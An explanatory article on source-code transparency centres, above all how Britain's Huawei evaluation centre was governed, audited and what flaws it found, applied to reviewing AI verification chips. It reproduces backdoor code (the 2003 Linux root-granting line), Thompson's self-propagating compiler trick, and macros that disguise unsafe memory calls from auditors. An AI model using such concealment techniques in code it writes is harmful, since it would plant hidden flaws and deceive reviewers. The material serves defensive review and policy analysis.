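# Source-code transparency centres and the review of AI verification chips

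## What a controlled review of source code can show

A source-code transparency centre is a site where a technology company lets approved visitors, most of them government specialists, inspect the code of its products. Source code is the text that programmers write, which is then converted into the version that machines run. Most commercial suppliers keep theirs secret, because a competitor could copy it and an attacker could search it for flaws. Transparency centres therefore limit what visitors may copy or disclose. Microsoft has run such a programme for governments since 2003, and the Russian security company Kaspersky also has centres. Britain had a more extensive arrangement with the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei, in which a permanent laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the company's equipment.

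Governments want such arrangements because they depend on products from suppliers they do not trust. A telephone network, an operating system or a chip may come from a company that answers to a foreign government and will not publish the design, and the buyer cannot see inside it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American designer of AI chips, to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator feared someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely, and that it demanded documents. An American proposal to put tracking and positioning functions into exported chips was behind the summons, according to Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips should have "no back doors, no kill switches, no spyware",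 according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. That may well be true of the H20, but a government that distrusts the supplier gains little from the supplier's word.

### Three ways to treat a design

If a supplier keeps the design secret, buyers get only the finished product, the manuals and the supplier's assurances. They can test how the product behaves. They can also try to take apart its machine-readable program, but this is slow because the names and comments that make source code readable are usually gone.

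The supplier can also publish its source code, as with the Linux operating system. Everyone, including rivals and attackers, can then see the design, and anyone who doubts a finding can repeat the check. However, publication does not guarantee that a competent person has reviewed the code.

Controlled review lies between these two. Approved people inspect unpublished code in a place and under conditions that the supplier agrees to. Microsoft admits only national government bodies and recognised international organisations, which must sign an agreement and show that they can protect confidential material. They get read-only access, through a web portal, to selected code from products such as Windows and Office, and they can visit secure centres for closer analysis.

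The review is limited because the supplier selects what to show and only a few people see it. If one government's reviewers are satisfied, a sceptic in another country has to rely on their word instead of the supplier's, which helps only if the sceptic trusts the reviewers. Two rival states can avoid this problem by each sending their own people, though they can still dispute how much the supplier let the reviewers see and whether the reviewers were able to understand it.

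### Two added lines in Linux

One small piece of code is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. In November 2003 someone broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux source code and added two lines, an episode that Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, a post from the university's centre for technology policy, sets out in detail:

```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
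        retval = -EINVAL;
```

The lines went into a function that programs call when they need to wait for an event. An expert reading quickly would take them for a routine check that returns an error if a program calls the function with a certain forbidden combination of options and its user number is zero. But the second half of the first line has a single equals sign, which in C, the language of the code, assigns a value; a comparison needs two. When a program uses the forbidden combination, the system therefore sets that program's user number to zero, the number of "root", the account that may do anything on the machine. C then treats the assigned zero as "false", so the error on the next line never occurs and the program carries on with full control. Ordinary calls to the function never reach the assignment, so ordinary use would not reveal the trick.

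Those two lines are source code, which a computer can't run directly. A program called a compiler translates them, along with the rest of the source code, into instructions for the machine. This process is called the build, a word that also means one product of the process. It produces the binary, the file that users install and that very few people can read. Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device, such as a router or a chip, that controls its hardware. It also starts as source code and goes through a build, and the manufacturer can often replace it after the sale.

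A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone intended it. A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control that somebody put in deliberately. The single equals sign in the Linux line was a vulnerability, and it was also a backdoor because an intruder planted it. If a programmer had typed it by mistake, it would have been only a vulnerability.

### Four questions

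A government that sends reviewers wants assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence, that the product does what the supplier claims and no more. It needs answers to four separate questions before a review in the reading room can give it that confidence.

- Is the code well made?
- Does it contain a backdoor?
- Is it the code that runs in the installed product?
- Will the answers still hold after the next update?

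Reviewers are best placed to judge how well the code was written. They can see, often from a sample, whether programmers used functions with a bad safety record, left old components in place or kept repeating the same mistakes. Well-written code can still contain a backdoor. The two lines added to Linux would have given an attacker control of the machine even if the surrounding code had been excellent. Code can also be poor without any sabotage. In 2019 the Oversight Board, which supervised the Huawei laboratory, found "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, according to a summary by the law firm Skadden (2019). This is limited reassurance for a network operator, because an attacker can use an accidental flaw as readily as a planted one, and a planted flaw is harder to identify among many accidental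 ones.

In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) split every backdoor into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. In the Linux lines, the input is the options a program passes to the function, the trigger is the forbidden combination, the payload is the assignment, and the privileged state is root. Thomas and Francillon analysed eleven real backdoors this way, including one in a D-Link router that skipped its normal login for any visitor whose browser sent a particular string. They found all eleven blatant and hold the manufacturers accountable, because nobody writes a secret string into a login check by accident.

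A reviewer who can read source code has a fair chance of finding backdoors of that sort, which supports controlled review. How strongly it does so is harder to say, because the eleven are all cases that somebody found, and such a list will underrepresent subtle backdoors.

Subtle backdoors look like mistakes. Thomas and Francillon distinguish intentional backdoors, which leave no room for an innocent reading, from accidental vulnerabilities, for which no evidence of intent exists. Between them are "deniable" backdoors, which look like bugs but can be argued, on non-technical grounds, to be deliberate. They conclude that technical evidence alone cannot distinguish a deniable backdoor from an accident. For example, a programming error that lets an attacker overrun a block of memory is a backdoor if the programmer meant it, but the code is the same either way. Reviewers can separate the two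 only by looking outside the code, at who made the change, when, and whether there was a legitimate reason for it.

The Linux attempt failed because Larry McVoy, a developer, noticed a change that had no pointer to a record of approval. The team then found that the change existed only in the copy of the code, not in the main store. They read the change itself only after the records had made them suspicious. Thomas and Francillon cite the episode as one in which version records can expose both the point of insertion and the author. The records did show the point of insertion, but the author had broken in, and nobody has publicly identified that person. A visitor to a transparency centre who sees only the current text of a program would see the suspicious line but none of its history, so it matters a good deal whether the supplier also opens its change records. Within a week of the attempt,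 Douglas Jones (2003), in *Thwarted Linux backdoor*, presented it to the examiners who inspected the source code of American voting machines behind closed doors as a good example of what they had to be ready to catch.

The Underhanded C Contest rewards harmless-looking programs that hide a malicious function. In 2015 entrants had to write software for a device that tells an arms-control inspector whether a warhead is real, and conceal a flaw that lets the inspected country pass off fakes. Linus Åkesson's winning program, in *Faking Fissile Material* (2016), is 66 lines long. The contest's partner was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear and other mass-casualty threats. NTI pointed out in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that no standards then existed for writing or reviewing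 code for arms-control verification. The contest shows that a program short enough to read in a few minutes can contain a flaw that a supplier could plausibly explain away as a bug, though it did not measure how often trained reviewers miss such flaws.

Even if reviewers have read all the source code and it is clean, the supplier could still ship a binary built from different code. The remedy is binary equivalence, which means showing that the installed binary corresponds to the reviewed source and explaining any differences. According to an Oversight Board report quoted in ITPro's *UK gov*, British officials wanted the laboratory to do this for every Huawei product in the country's networks by building a binary from the source code it held and showing that the installed one was equivalent.

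Even if the reviewed source code compiles to exactly the binary being checked, that binary can contain a backdoor that the source does not show. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes how he changed a compiler so that it added a second password of his own whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords at login. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into every new compiler. He compiled this version, installed the resulting binary, and deleted the changes from the source. After that, the source of both programs looked clean, but every new build of the login program accepted his password, and every new build of the compiler contained both changes.

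Reviewers who rebuilt the login program with that compiler would get a binary identical to the supplier's, and both would contain the backdoor. They would need to trust the compiler or bring another. Thompson added that such tricks are harder to detect in lower-level programs, and that one in a processor's microcode, the instructions beneath ordinary software, would be almost impossible to find.

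A review covers only one version of a product, and suppliers frequently release new ones, often to fix flaws that reviewers have reported. XZ Utils, a compression tool with public source code, had a backdoor in two releases from early 2024. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added it, and the developer Andres Freund exposed it in late March. Even a careful review of the previous release would have missed the backdoor because it was not yet there.

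Secure Boot, the usual safeguard against unauthorised updates, lets a device run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature (Petrie and Aarne, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). This stops outsiders from running their own firmware on the device but does not protect a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer. Some devices also refuse firmware with an old version number, to stop attackers from reinstalling a version with a known flaw, so a government that objects to an update may be unable to return to the version it reviewed. One answer is to review continuously, as the Banbury laboratory did. By the end of 2020 it had been operating for ten years, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

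All four questions also apply to AI verification chips, where they are harder to answer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip, or a secure module beside an AI processor, that would produce evidence of whether its owner keeps to agreed limits on computing. It would show, for example, how large a workload was or how many hours the processors ran, without exposing the work itself. The state that hosts the chip would want to inspect it for hidden tracking or a remote off switch, the same fears that China's regulator cited in the H20 affair. The state that makes it would want to know that no flaw lets the host produce false evidence, and that the firmware in a foreign data centre is still the firmware it approved. If the maker runs the same chips at home, the host would also worry that a weakness known only to the maker would let it exceed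 the limits while its own chips certified compliance. Petrie and Aarne therefore require that the device contain neither surveillance backdoors nor intentional flaws that insiders could use, and that it accept an update only when enough of the designated parties have authorised it. It is less settled how much of the design each side must see. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the devices would have to be fully open source before all parties could trust them, whereas *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that extensive disclosure of the design, combined with checks on the hardware, could answer a verifier's distrust of the chip's makers.

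## How Britain's Huawei evaluation centre was owned, staffed and supervised

In 2005 the British operator BT signed a contract with Huawei for routers and other equipment, part of a £10 billion rebuilding of its network. BT had told government officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested in the contract, but the officials did not tell ministers until 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. The officials knew the government had legal powers to intervene, including by demanding access to source code, but judged that the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using them would be too significant.

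For the first five years BT managed the risk, with help from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Huawei then won contracts with other operators, and in 2010 the government raised its concerns with the company and suggested an evaluation centre. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury that November under a written agreement between Huawei and the government. Huawei owned and fully funded it. The company had a commercial reason to agree, since a good record in Britain could help it in other countries. Australia later shut it out of a national broadband project, reportedly on security grounds.

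The Cabinet Office told the Committee that the government wanted the centre to reduce the risk of using Huawei equipment to about the level of other established manufacturers, including large American ones. It did not expect the centre to find every vulnerability. GCHQ had said in 2008 that the equipment held over a million lines of code and that nobody could read that much and be sure of having found everything.

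The centre was one of four protections. Operators were also supposed to design their networks to limit the reach of Huawei equipment and make any misuse easy to spot. GCHQ did its own technical work to check the centre's findings. Operators' contracts with Huawei were meant to support the whole scheme, but GCHQ called them "the most fragile part". Operators did not have to use the centre, and in 2013 only three of the five that bought from Huawei did.

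The centre also started slowly. It needed both the code specific to each product and the "platform" code that many products share, but Huawei did not begin to release both until March 2012, sixteen months after the centre opened. GCHQ admitted that this had been a "major issue".

### The objection of 2013

The Committee found that Huawei employed the centre's staff, 22 people in January 2013, all British nationals. It had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it. It called Huawei's employment of the staff a "self-policing arrangement" that was unlikely to provide the necessary assurance, or to be seen to provide it, and strongly recommended that GCHQ employ them instead. If that proved impossible, it wanted GCHQ at least to audit the centre's work and the government to be involved in choosing the staff.

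GCHQ defended the arrangement. The director was a former GCHQ deputy director with 40 years' experience, and he alone controlled the centre's budget and hiring. No Chinese national had a say in the pay or promotion of the technical staff. GCHQ also saw advantages in having Huawei employees do the work. These employees could press the company's engineers in China to improve, which outside contractors had lacked the influence to do, and could use Huawei's internal defect database, which the company almost never opened to third parties.

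The Committee was not persuaded. It replied that better engineering gives no added protection against a vulnerability created on purpose. It also said that Huawei might have commercial reasons to keep the database from another company, but that those reasons would not apply to GCHQ.

Ministers accepted the call for a review. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) also answered the complaint that the centre had arrived years after the BT contract, explaining that BT's own precautions had sufficed until Huawei began to sell to others. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, carried out the review and rejected the Committee's main recommendation. In the UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he noted that Huawei's products contained code from hundreds of other suppliers,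 and that its non-disclosure agreements with them would complicate access for anyone Huawei did not employ. This is a better argument than the one about the database, because the secrets belonged to third parties and Huawei could not waive the agreements on its own. Darroch also thought that the taxpayer might become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its British customers.

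He judged that the centre was already independent enough, although some of the arrangements behind its independence were informal. He reported that, after some early problems, Huawei was supplying equipment and code without delay, and that every vulnerability found so far could be explained as a genuine design weakness or coding error. A backdoor designed to be deniable could be explained the same way.

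Darroch accepted the Committee's fallback proposal. GCHQ could already veto recruits through security vetting, and he recommended that it also lead the choice of senior staff. He called for an Oversight Board to supervise the centre, a yearly audit of the centre's independence, and a written agreement on how quickly Huawei must supply code and equipment.

### The Oversight Board

The HCSEC Oversight Board first met in 2014. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired it, and continued to do so as chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), now GCHQ's cyber security arm. The deputy chair was Ryan Ding, an executive director on Huawei's main board. The membership list the Board published in 2021 also included two more Huawei executives, the centre's managing director, five British officials (counting the chair), and security executives from BT and Vodafone. The BT and Vodafone members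 attended as individual experts and had to withdraw from any discussion from which their companies stood to gain.

The Board's task was to "oversee and ensure the independence, competence and overall effectiveness" of the centre and to report each year to the National Security Adviser. He passed the report to the National Security Council and the Committee, so that ministers and Parliament could judge whether the risk was under control. The Board dealt only with products that mattered to British national security, and the NCSC alone decided which those were. The Board stayed out of the centre's daily work, had no say over Huawei's engineering worldwide, and could not tell an operator what to buy.

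The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the right to decide if members disagreed, so the Huawei executives on the Board could not block a report. The Board adopted its reports unanimously, including those of 2019 and 2020, which severely criticised Huawei's software. Outsiders do not know how much the members bargained over the wording, but Huawei could hardly dismiss as propaganda findings that its own executives had accepted.

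### Staff whom Huawei paid and Britain vetted

The centre's staff grew from 22 in early 2013 to about 30 by 2016 and 38 at the end of 2018, then stood at 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. Huawei paid them, but nobody could stay without Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires of its intelligence staff. The NCSC sponsored the applications, which typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until they were cleared. One recruit failed vetting in 2018 and had to leave, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019).

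Few people had the skills the centre needed, and vetting reduced the number it could hire. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications, held 115 telephone interviews and 29 interviews in person, and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, and one withdrew before starting. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2016) noted that the centre relied on "a few very talented people" for its research. The team was small for the amount of code it had to examine, and money alone could not have enlarged it quickly.

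GCHQ chaired the panel that selected people for the three most senior posts, the managing director and the two heads below. Huawei also sat on the panel, and the choice had to be unanimous, so neither side could install a director whom the other distrusted. The first vacancy under the new rules came in 2015. Ciaran Martin of GCHQ chaired the panel, which included Huawei's global head of cyber security, and they chose David Pollington from Microsoft. He then travelled to Shenzhen, where Huawei ratified the appointment.

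When the centre moved to larger premises in 2018, both sides had to agree on the site. British government security teams checked that it was secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all of the company's source code. The new laboratories could reproduce several operators' networks at once, so staff no longer had to dismantle one test network to make room for the next.

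### What the centre tested

The centre did two main kinds of test. In a product evaluation, staff examined one piece of equipment by itself, largely with automated tools, some of which they had written for Huawei's code. In a solution evaluation, they copied part of an operator's network, using the operator's own settings where possible, and attacked it as an intruder might. Solution evaluations took longer, and since 2012 the centre had aimed to complete four a year.

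The operators, the NCSC and the centre drew up the yearly programme together. From 2015 they ranked types of equipment by how easily an attacker could reach them and how much harm a compromise could do, given how widely the equipment was used and what information it handled. They rated the radio access network, meaning the masts and controllers that connect mobile phones, a significant risk and gave it a matching share of the effort. The method used no facts about Huawei except its market share, so it could have ranked any supplier's products.

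A technical director of the NCSC signed off the final list. By default the Board learned that he had approved the programme but not what it contained, because an operator's request to test a product could reveal its launch plans to competitors. The auditors objected in their second report that the Board might therefore not notice if Huawei had pushed the centre to change its plans. Only GCHQ, and later the NCSC, could check for that.

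The centre completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018, 42 in 2019 and 24 in 2020. It also completed three solution evaluations in 2018, four in 2019 and five in 2020. The NCSC wanted every relevant product in Britain evaluated at least once every two years, and the centre was meeting this goal in 2019. Product evaluations fell in 2020 mostly because staff could do the core work only inside the secure building, where pandemic lockdown rules limited their numbers. American sanctions on Huawei also hampered the centre that year, and in November Huawei moved it into a new company to keep it running.

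These totals measure how much the centre covered, but not how thoroughly. The Board called product evaluation "relatively mechanistic", and automated tools are good at finding common mistakes. They are poor at finding a deliberately disguised backdoor, which was the danger that had worried the Committee.

The auditors noted in their first report that Huawei had also used the centre to evaluate products for customers abroad. GCHQ knew about this, and the British programme had not suffered, but the director had no written right to refuse such work or to put British work first. This was still unresolved a year later.

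### Who received the findings

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), from 2012 the centre sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. This was so that the NCSC could judge the risk to the country, the operators could protect their networks, and Huawei could repair the product.

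The centre sent its reports to Huawei, the NCSC and the network operators at the same time. This kept Huawei from pressing its own employees to soften the reports before others saw them. It also avoided the suspicion Huawei might have had if the NCSC had seen them first, that GCHQ, which also gathers intelligence, was keeping useful flaws for itself. The drawback was that engineers in China learned of a weakness in British networks as soon as the operators did, and usually before anyone could fix it.

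The rule had one exception. If a vulnerability was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the full details from Huawei while British operators protected themselves. The Board described such cases as rare and recorded that one arose in 2019. Huawei therefore had to accept that the British side might temporarily know more about its product than it did.

The rule was not always followed. In 2019 the auditors found three reports that had reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators. All three concerned low-impact flaws, and the centre changed its software so that a report for Huawei could not be generated until one existed for the British recipients. In 2015 GCHQ let an encryption key expire, and the centre could not send it any evaluation reports from 1 July to 20 November. During that time the centre raised the significant issues with GCHQ directly, and the operators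 still received their reports.

### What the auditors tested

The Board hired the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre every year from 2014. The British government paid, and the auditors held Developed Vetting clearance. They had to establish whether the centre could work without undue influence from the rest of Huawei, so they examined its budget, personnel, purchasing, programme planning and reporting, and the help it received from the company. They accepted that the centre had to keep within a budget agreed with Huawei.

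The Board left three matters out of the audit. The auditors did not judge whether it was sensible for the supplier to own the centre, which had been the Committee's objection. They did not assess the staff's skill or the quality of the tests, which GCHQ and later the NCSC reviewed. They also did not check who could enter the building or access its computers. They could therefore confirm that Huawei's managers had no improper influence over budgets and plans, but could not rule out that someone at Huawei had found a way to read the centre's files. British security teams had approved the building, though the Board did not publish their assessment.

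Each year the auditors judged the controls effective and reported a few weaknesses. In their first audit, they found that Huawei's headquarters could set staff bonuses without the explicit approval of the centre's managers. The centre corrected this, and its managers then awarded the bonuses. In the second, they found that the chief executive of Huawei's British company still decided the managing director's bonus, a large part of his pay, and could use it to reward or punish him. GCHQ and the Board had known of this risk from the start and accepted it as reasonable.

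Late deliveries from Huawei were a recurring complaint. The company had 15 working days to supply software that the centre requested and 21 weeks to supply hardware. In the second audit, one of four software requests in the auditors' sample took 30 days and one of 21 hardware requests was late. The Board accepted that customs and a fault in the transfer system were to blame. In 2019, three of 27 software requests and five of 30 hardware requests missed the limit, and one of the software delays held up a scheduled review until the managing director intervened. In 2020, six of nine hardware requests were late.

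The Board accepted the delays each time because they had done little or no harm to the work, and in 2015 staff at the centre told the auditors that the limits were "aspirational". That may be fair when the programme can be rearranged around a late router. But Darroch had wanted formal limits so that evaluations would not be delayed. By 2021 the Board listed the late deliveries as unresolved, and it had made similar findings in earlier years. The published reports record no penalty for Huawei.

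In the last of these audits, Ernst & Young found that Huawei had been late in replacing the letter of authority that gave the centre's managing director control over money, staff and purchasing. Huawei's headquarters issued the letter, and the one in force had expired on 20 December 2020. For a time, the centre therefore lacked the document on which its independence from Huawei rested, and only Huawei could supply it. The Board reported in June 2021 that Huawei had since put this right. The Board had earlier kept the letter out of its published reports for commercial reasons, so outsiders could not judge how much freedom it gave.

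### A limit on the choice of products

The Board's 2021 report also contains a complaint that no audit had raised. The Board insisted that the NCSC must be free to decide, "in its sole discretion", which products the centre analysed, without being constrained "legally or practically". During 2020, "a contractual matter" limited that discretion in practice. It arose from uncertainty about the Telecommunications (Security) Bill, which Parliament was considering and which would give the government new powers over suppliers such as Huawei. The Board did not identify the contract or list the products affected.

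The auditors had passed the controls on programme planning for the same year. The two judgements are compatible because the auditors tested whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and a contract can narrow the choice of products without such interference. The Board repeated the demand in its conclusions and recorded Huawei's response in one sentence: "Huawei understands the Oversight Board's position."

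## What the Oversight Board found in Huawei's products

For its first three years, the Oversight Board gave ministers good news. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) described any risks to national security from Huawei's place in Britain's critical networks as "sufficiently mitigated". The Board was mainly reporting that managers ran the centre properly, as The Register (2015) pointed out, and it gave no detail of the technology or threats the centre investigated. Ryan Ding, the deputy chair from Huawei, said the company was pleased to help reassure its British customers about the quality of its products, according to Trusted Reviews' *Huawei cleared as security risk to UK, report finds*.

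The HCSEC Oversight Board reached the same conclusion in 2016, and again in its 2017 report to the UK National Security Adviser. In hindsight this looks generous, because British officials had been raising quality problems with Huawei since 2011, and the Board's own 2016 report had mentioned that the company's programmers used functions with a bad safety record.

### "Limited assurance"

The Board changed its verdict in July 2018. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), it told the National Security Adviser that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks. One reason was that Huawei's build process did not give repeatable results, so the centre could not show that the code it had read was the code in the equipment. The other was that NCSC officials visiting Shenzhen in September 2017 had found that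 Huawei did not properly control all the software it took from other companies. Some of this software, including parts critical to security, would lose long-term support in 2020, but Huawei intended to keep many products that contained it in service for longer.

In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board explained that "limited assurance" was a judgment about whether the centre could keep supplying the information Britain needed to manage the risk over the long term. The Board was not judging how secure British networks were at the time, which was a matter for the operators, the regulator and other parts of government. It added that the networks were no more vulnerable than a year earlier, and that operators could plan better protections because of what the centre had told them.

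The Board could give limited assurance only for equipment already in Britain, because the centre had studied that equipment for years and knew its faults fairly well. Huawei's teams worked in different ways, so the NCSC could not assume that what it knew about one product applied to another. It thought new problems were "highly likely" in products the centre had not yet examined.

The Board could only advise, even on products under examination. One operator had installed a new Huawei system for handling text messages despite problems with its evaluation. The operator expected to upgrade to the next version, which the centre would evaluate, but had not done so by the time of the 2018 report.

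### Several hundred flaws in a year

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board considered this number broadly in line with earlier years, because the centre had also evaluated more products. Many of the flaws were serious, and most were of familiar kinds. Some let an outsider overrun a block of memory by sending a badly formed message, and others let an outsider crash the equipment. The centre also found weak encryption, mistakes in program logic, and default passwords or similar credentials. Some serious flaws it had reported in earlier evaluations remained in newer versions.

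An attacker who knew of such flaws and could reach the equipment might be able to read users' traffic, change the network's settings or shut down part of the network. Reaching the equipment would have been difficult, because most British operators had designed their networks to keep outsiders away from anything that did not need to be publicly accessible.

The number of reported flaws in 2019 was well above the 2018 level. The NCSC attributed the rise to the centre's growing skill and a few particularly badly written components, and did not think that Huawei's products had got worse. A yearly total depends on how hard the staff look and where, so it is a poor measure of whether a supplier is improving unless the reviews are comparable.

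### Two versions of a 4G base station

In June 2018 the Board asked the centre to do this for one product, the LTE eNodeB, Huawei's 4G base station, which connects phones by radio to the rest of the network. The centre compared two successive major versions of its software. Huawei had intended the later one to include all its engineering improvements, so it should have been clearly better. The NCSC hoped for broad and consistent progress, though it did not expect perfection.

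The clearest measurements concern OpenSSL, a widely used library of code for encrypted connections. OpenSSL often has to process data from strangers, so its users need to keep it up to date. The earlier version of the base station's software had 70 full copies of OpenSSL from four releases. It also had 304 partial copies from 14 releases, fragments from ten releases, and many files that Huawei's programmers had taken from OpenSSL and altered.

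Such duplication is dangerous because it makes flaws harder to fix. When someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, its developers publish a corrected release, and a company that keeps one shared copy replaces it once. Huawei's engineers would have had to find every copy, work out which release it came from, and decide whether the flaw applied. They also could not have replaced the files they had altered without losing their own changes.

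The later version had six full copies of OpenSSL from two releases and 17 partial copies from three. This was a large improvement, but the number of full copies understated the remaining problem, because the fragments from ten releases and the altered files were still there. The later version also appeared to contain code open to ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006. An attacker could have learned about these without any inside knowledge of Huawei.

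The cause was company-wide. At a technical meeting in Shanghai that June, Huawei presented its process for managing components and some evidence that its staff followed it. The NCSC picked OpenSSL as a test case and had engineers query Huawei's live development database. The results showed that the company allowed its products to use an "unmanageable number" of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known vulnerabilities. The officials could run the query only because they were at Huawei's site with its engineers present. A reviewer with a copy of the finished code in a reading room would have seen the duplicates but not the rules that allowed them.

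### Unsafe functions behind safe names

The centre also measured how the base station's programs handled memory. Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes for a name arriving over the network. In C, a programmer can store the name there with memcpy, a function that copies a specified number of bytes without checking whether they fit. If the message gives the name's length as 200 bytes and the program uses that number unchecked, memcpy writes 184 bytes past the end of the space and overwrites whatever is stored there. This can include the address of the next instruction, and an attacker who controls that address may be able to take over the machine.

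Safer versions of these functions also take the size of the destination and do not copy more than that. Huawei had required its programmers to follow secure coding rules, including safe memory handling, since 2013. The centre checked the binary on a public-facing processing board in the base station and counted the direct calls to three families of functions.

| Family | What the functions do | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
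|---|---|---|---|---|
| memcpy | copy a given number of bytes | over 5,000 | over 600 | about 11% |
| strcpy | copy text up to its end marker | over 1,400 | over 400 | about 22% |
| sprintf | assemble text from a template | over 2,000 | almost 200 | about 9% |

An unsafe call can be harmless, for example if the programmer checked the length a few lines earlier or the data is always short. But this board took in data from untrusted sources, and its operating system had none of the modern defences that limit the damage when a check is missing. The safety of each of the roughly 1,200 unsafe calls therefore depended on the programmer having been careful.

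Some calls only looked safe. Before a C program is compiled, a preliminary step replaces certain names with other text, following definitions the programmers have written. The centre found definitions of this form:

```
#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)
```

A programmer who writes the name on the left supplies the size of the destination, destMax, and expects a check. The definition throws that number away and calls the ordinary unsafe function. The centre found another form that defeats the check in a subtler way:

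```
#define ANOTHER_MEMCPY(dest,src,size) memcpy_s((dest),(size),(src),(size))
```

This code does call a safe function, memcpy_s, but it also passes the number of bytes to copy as the size of the destination. The function therefore compares a number with itself and always finds that the data fit.

A search of the source code for unsafe names would have missed calls of the first form, because they have safe names there. They can be identified as unsafe in the binary, where the replacement has already happened. Calls of the second form would still count as safe in the binary, so the percentages in the table may be too low. The centre also left out indirect calls.

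The Board concluded that in some cases developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". Any such developers were most likely hiding it from their own company, which is also the most innocent explanation. If managers ban a list of function names and enforce the ban with automated tools, a programmer can comply most quickly by renaming the function. The centre also found that developers had wrongly switched off warnings from such tools. The Board did not say who had written the definitions or why, but whatever the motive, the definitions would have made an outside auditor's work "exceptionally hard".

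### An old operating system and a faulty repair

Much of Huawei's equipment in Britain ran on an old operating system from another company, which the Board did not name. All programs on it share one area of memory and run as one user, so an attacker who breaks into any of them can take control of the rest. The supplier was due to end mainstream support in 2020. Huawei bought extended support, which would fix new flaws but could not change the system's design.

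Replacing the old operating system was hard. Huawei offered its own Linux-based one, but the NCSC doubted that the company could maintain it, and existing programs would need careful adaptation to its stricter memory rules. Some circuit boards were too weak to run it and needed replacing. Work in the networks began 18 months after the NCSC discovered the problem. By the end of 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected boards, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board.

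They moved much faster in 2020, when they dealt with a further 35 per cent, often by sending engineers to the equipment during the pandemic. Another 23 per cent came off the list because they reached the end of their supported life, though operators may not have taken them out. The remaining 25 per cent were still in use and in support. The Board called this progress "remarkable" in the circumstances and expected the risk to be manageable after another year's work.

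In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed access equipment, which connects homes and offices to the network over fixed lines, and the old system made the problem worse. The vulnerabilities were in the code that handles messages from users, where an attacker could most easily reach them. British operators had to take "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. The code was so poor that the NCSC told Huawei to rewrite it completely and redesign the product's security.

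Huawei repaired the specific flaws within the agreed time, but in doing so its engineers added a command that switched off the product's extra layers of protection, which were meant to limit the damage when something else fails. The NCSC described this as "a complete lack of security awareness". Huawei had also rewritten only part of the code by the end of the year. During 2020 it rewrote more, the centre examined the new code, and the HCSEC Oversight Board recorded that Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities. The product had already been through the company's improvement programme when the centre found them, which casts doubt on how well the programme worked.

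### The promise of two billion dollars

Huawei began that programme after it failed to give the Board an acceptable plan for fixing a single product, the 4G base station. The Board had asked for the plan in September 2018 and set a deadline of 19 October, later extended by a week. Most of Huawei's document was a general security analysis of what a base station does, drawn mainly from an American government guide. It described how Huawei's processes were supposed to work, although the centre had just shown that they did not work that way. The NCSC and the operators rejected it. After another four weeks, Huawei gave a presentation that showed no real progress.

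The NCSC wrote to Huawei again on the Board's behalf. This time the company accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend 2 billion dollars over five years on transforming it across the company. The Board welcomed the money but called it "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It also noted that Huawei had made strongly worded commitments since a 2012 white paper, and that it had seen no improvement. It would want evidence from several versions of several products, because Huawei might have made a special effort on a single good build for a British inspection.

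The Board's scepticism was reasonable, but nobody could fairly have expected a transformed company by the end of 2019, because the NCSC's technical director thought a change of this size would take roughly five years at best. The NCSC was looking for signs that the change had begun, and it reported "no sign of genuine transformation". It had not seen a credible plan or a reasonable division of the money. Huawei's 5G products were only slightly better than its 4G ones. The company had fixed most of the individual faults identified in earlier reports, but the NCSC suspected that it was fixing them only for Britain.

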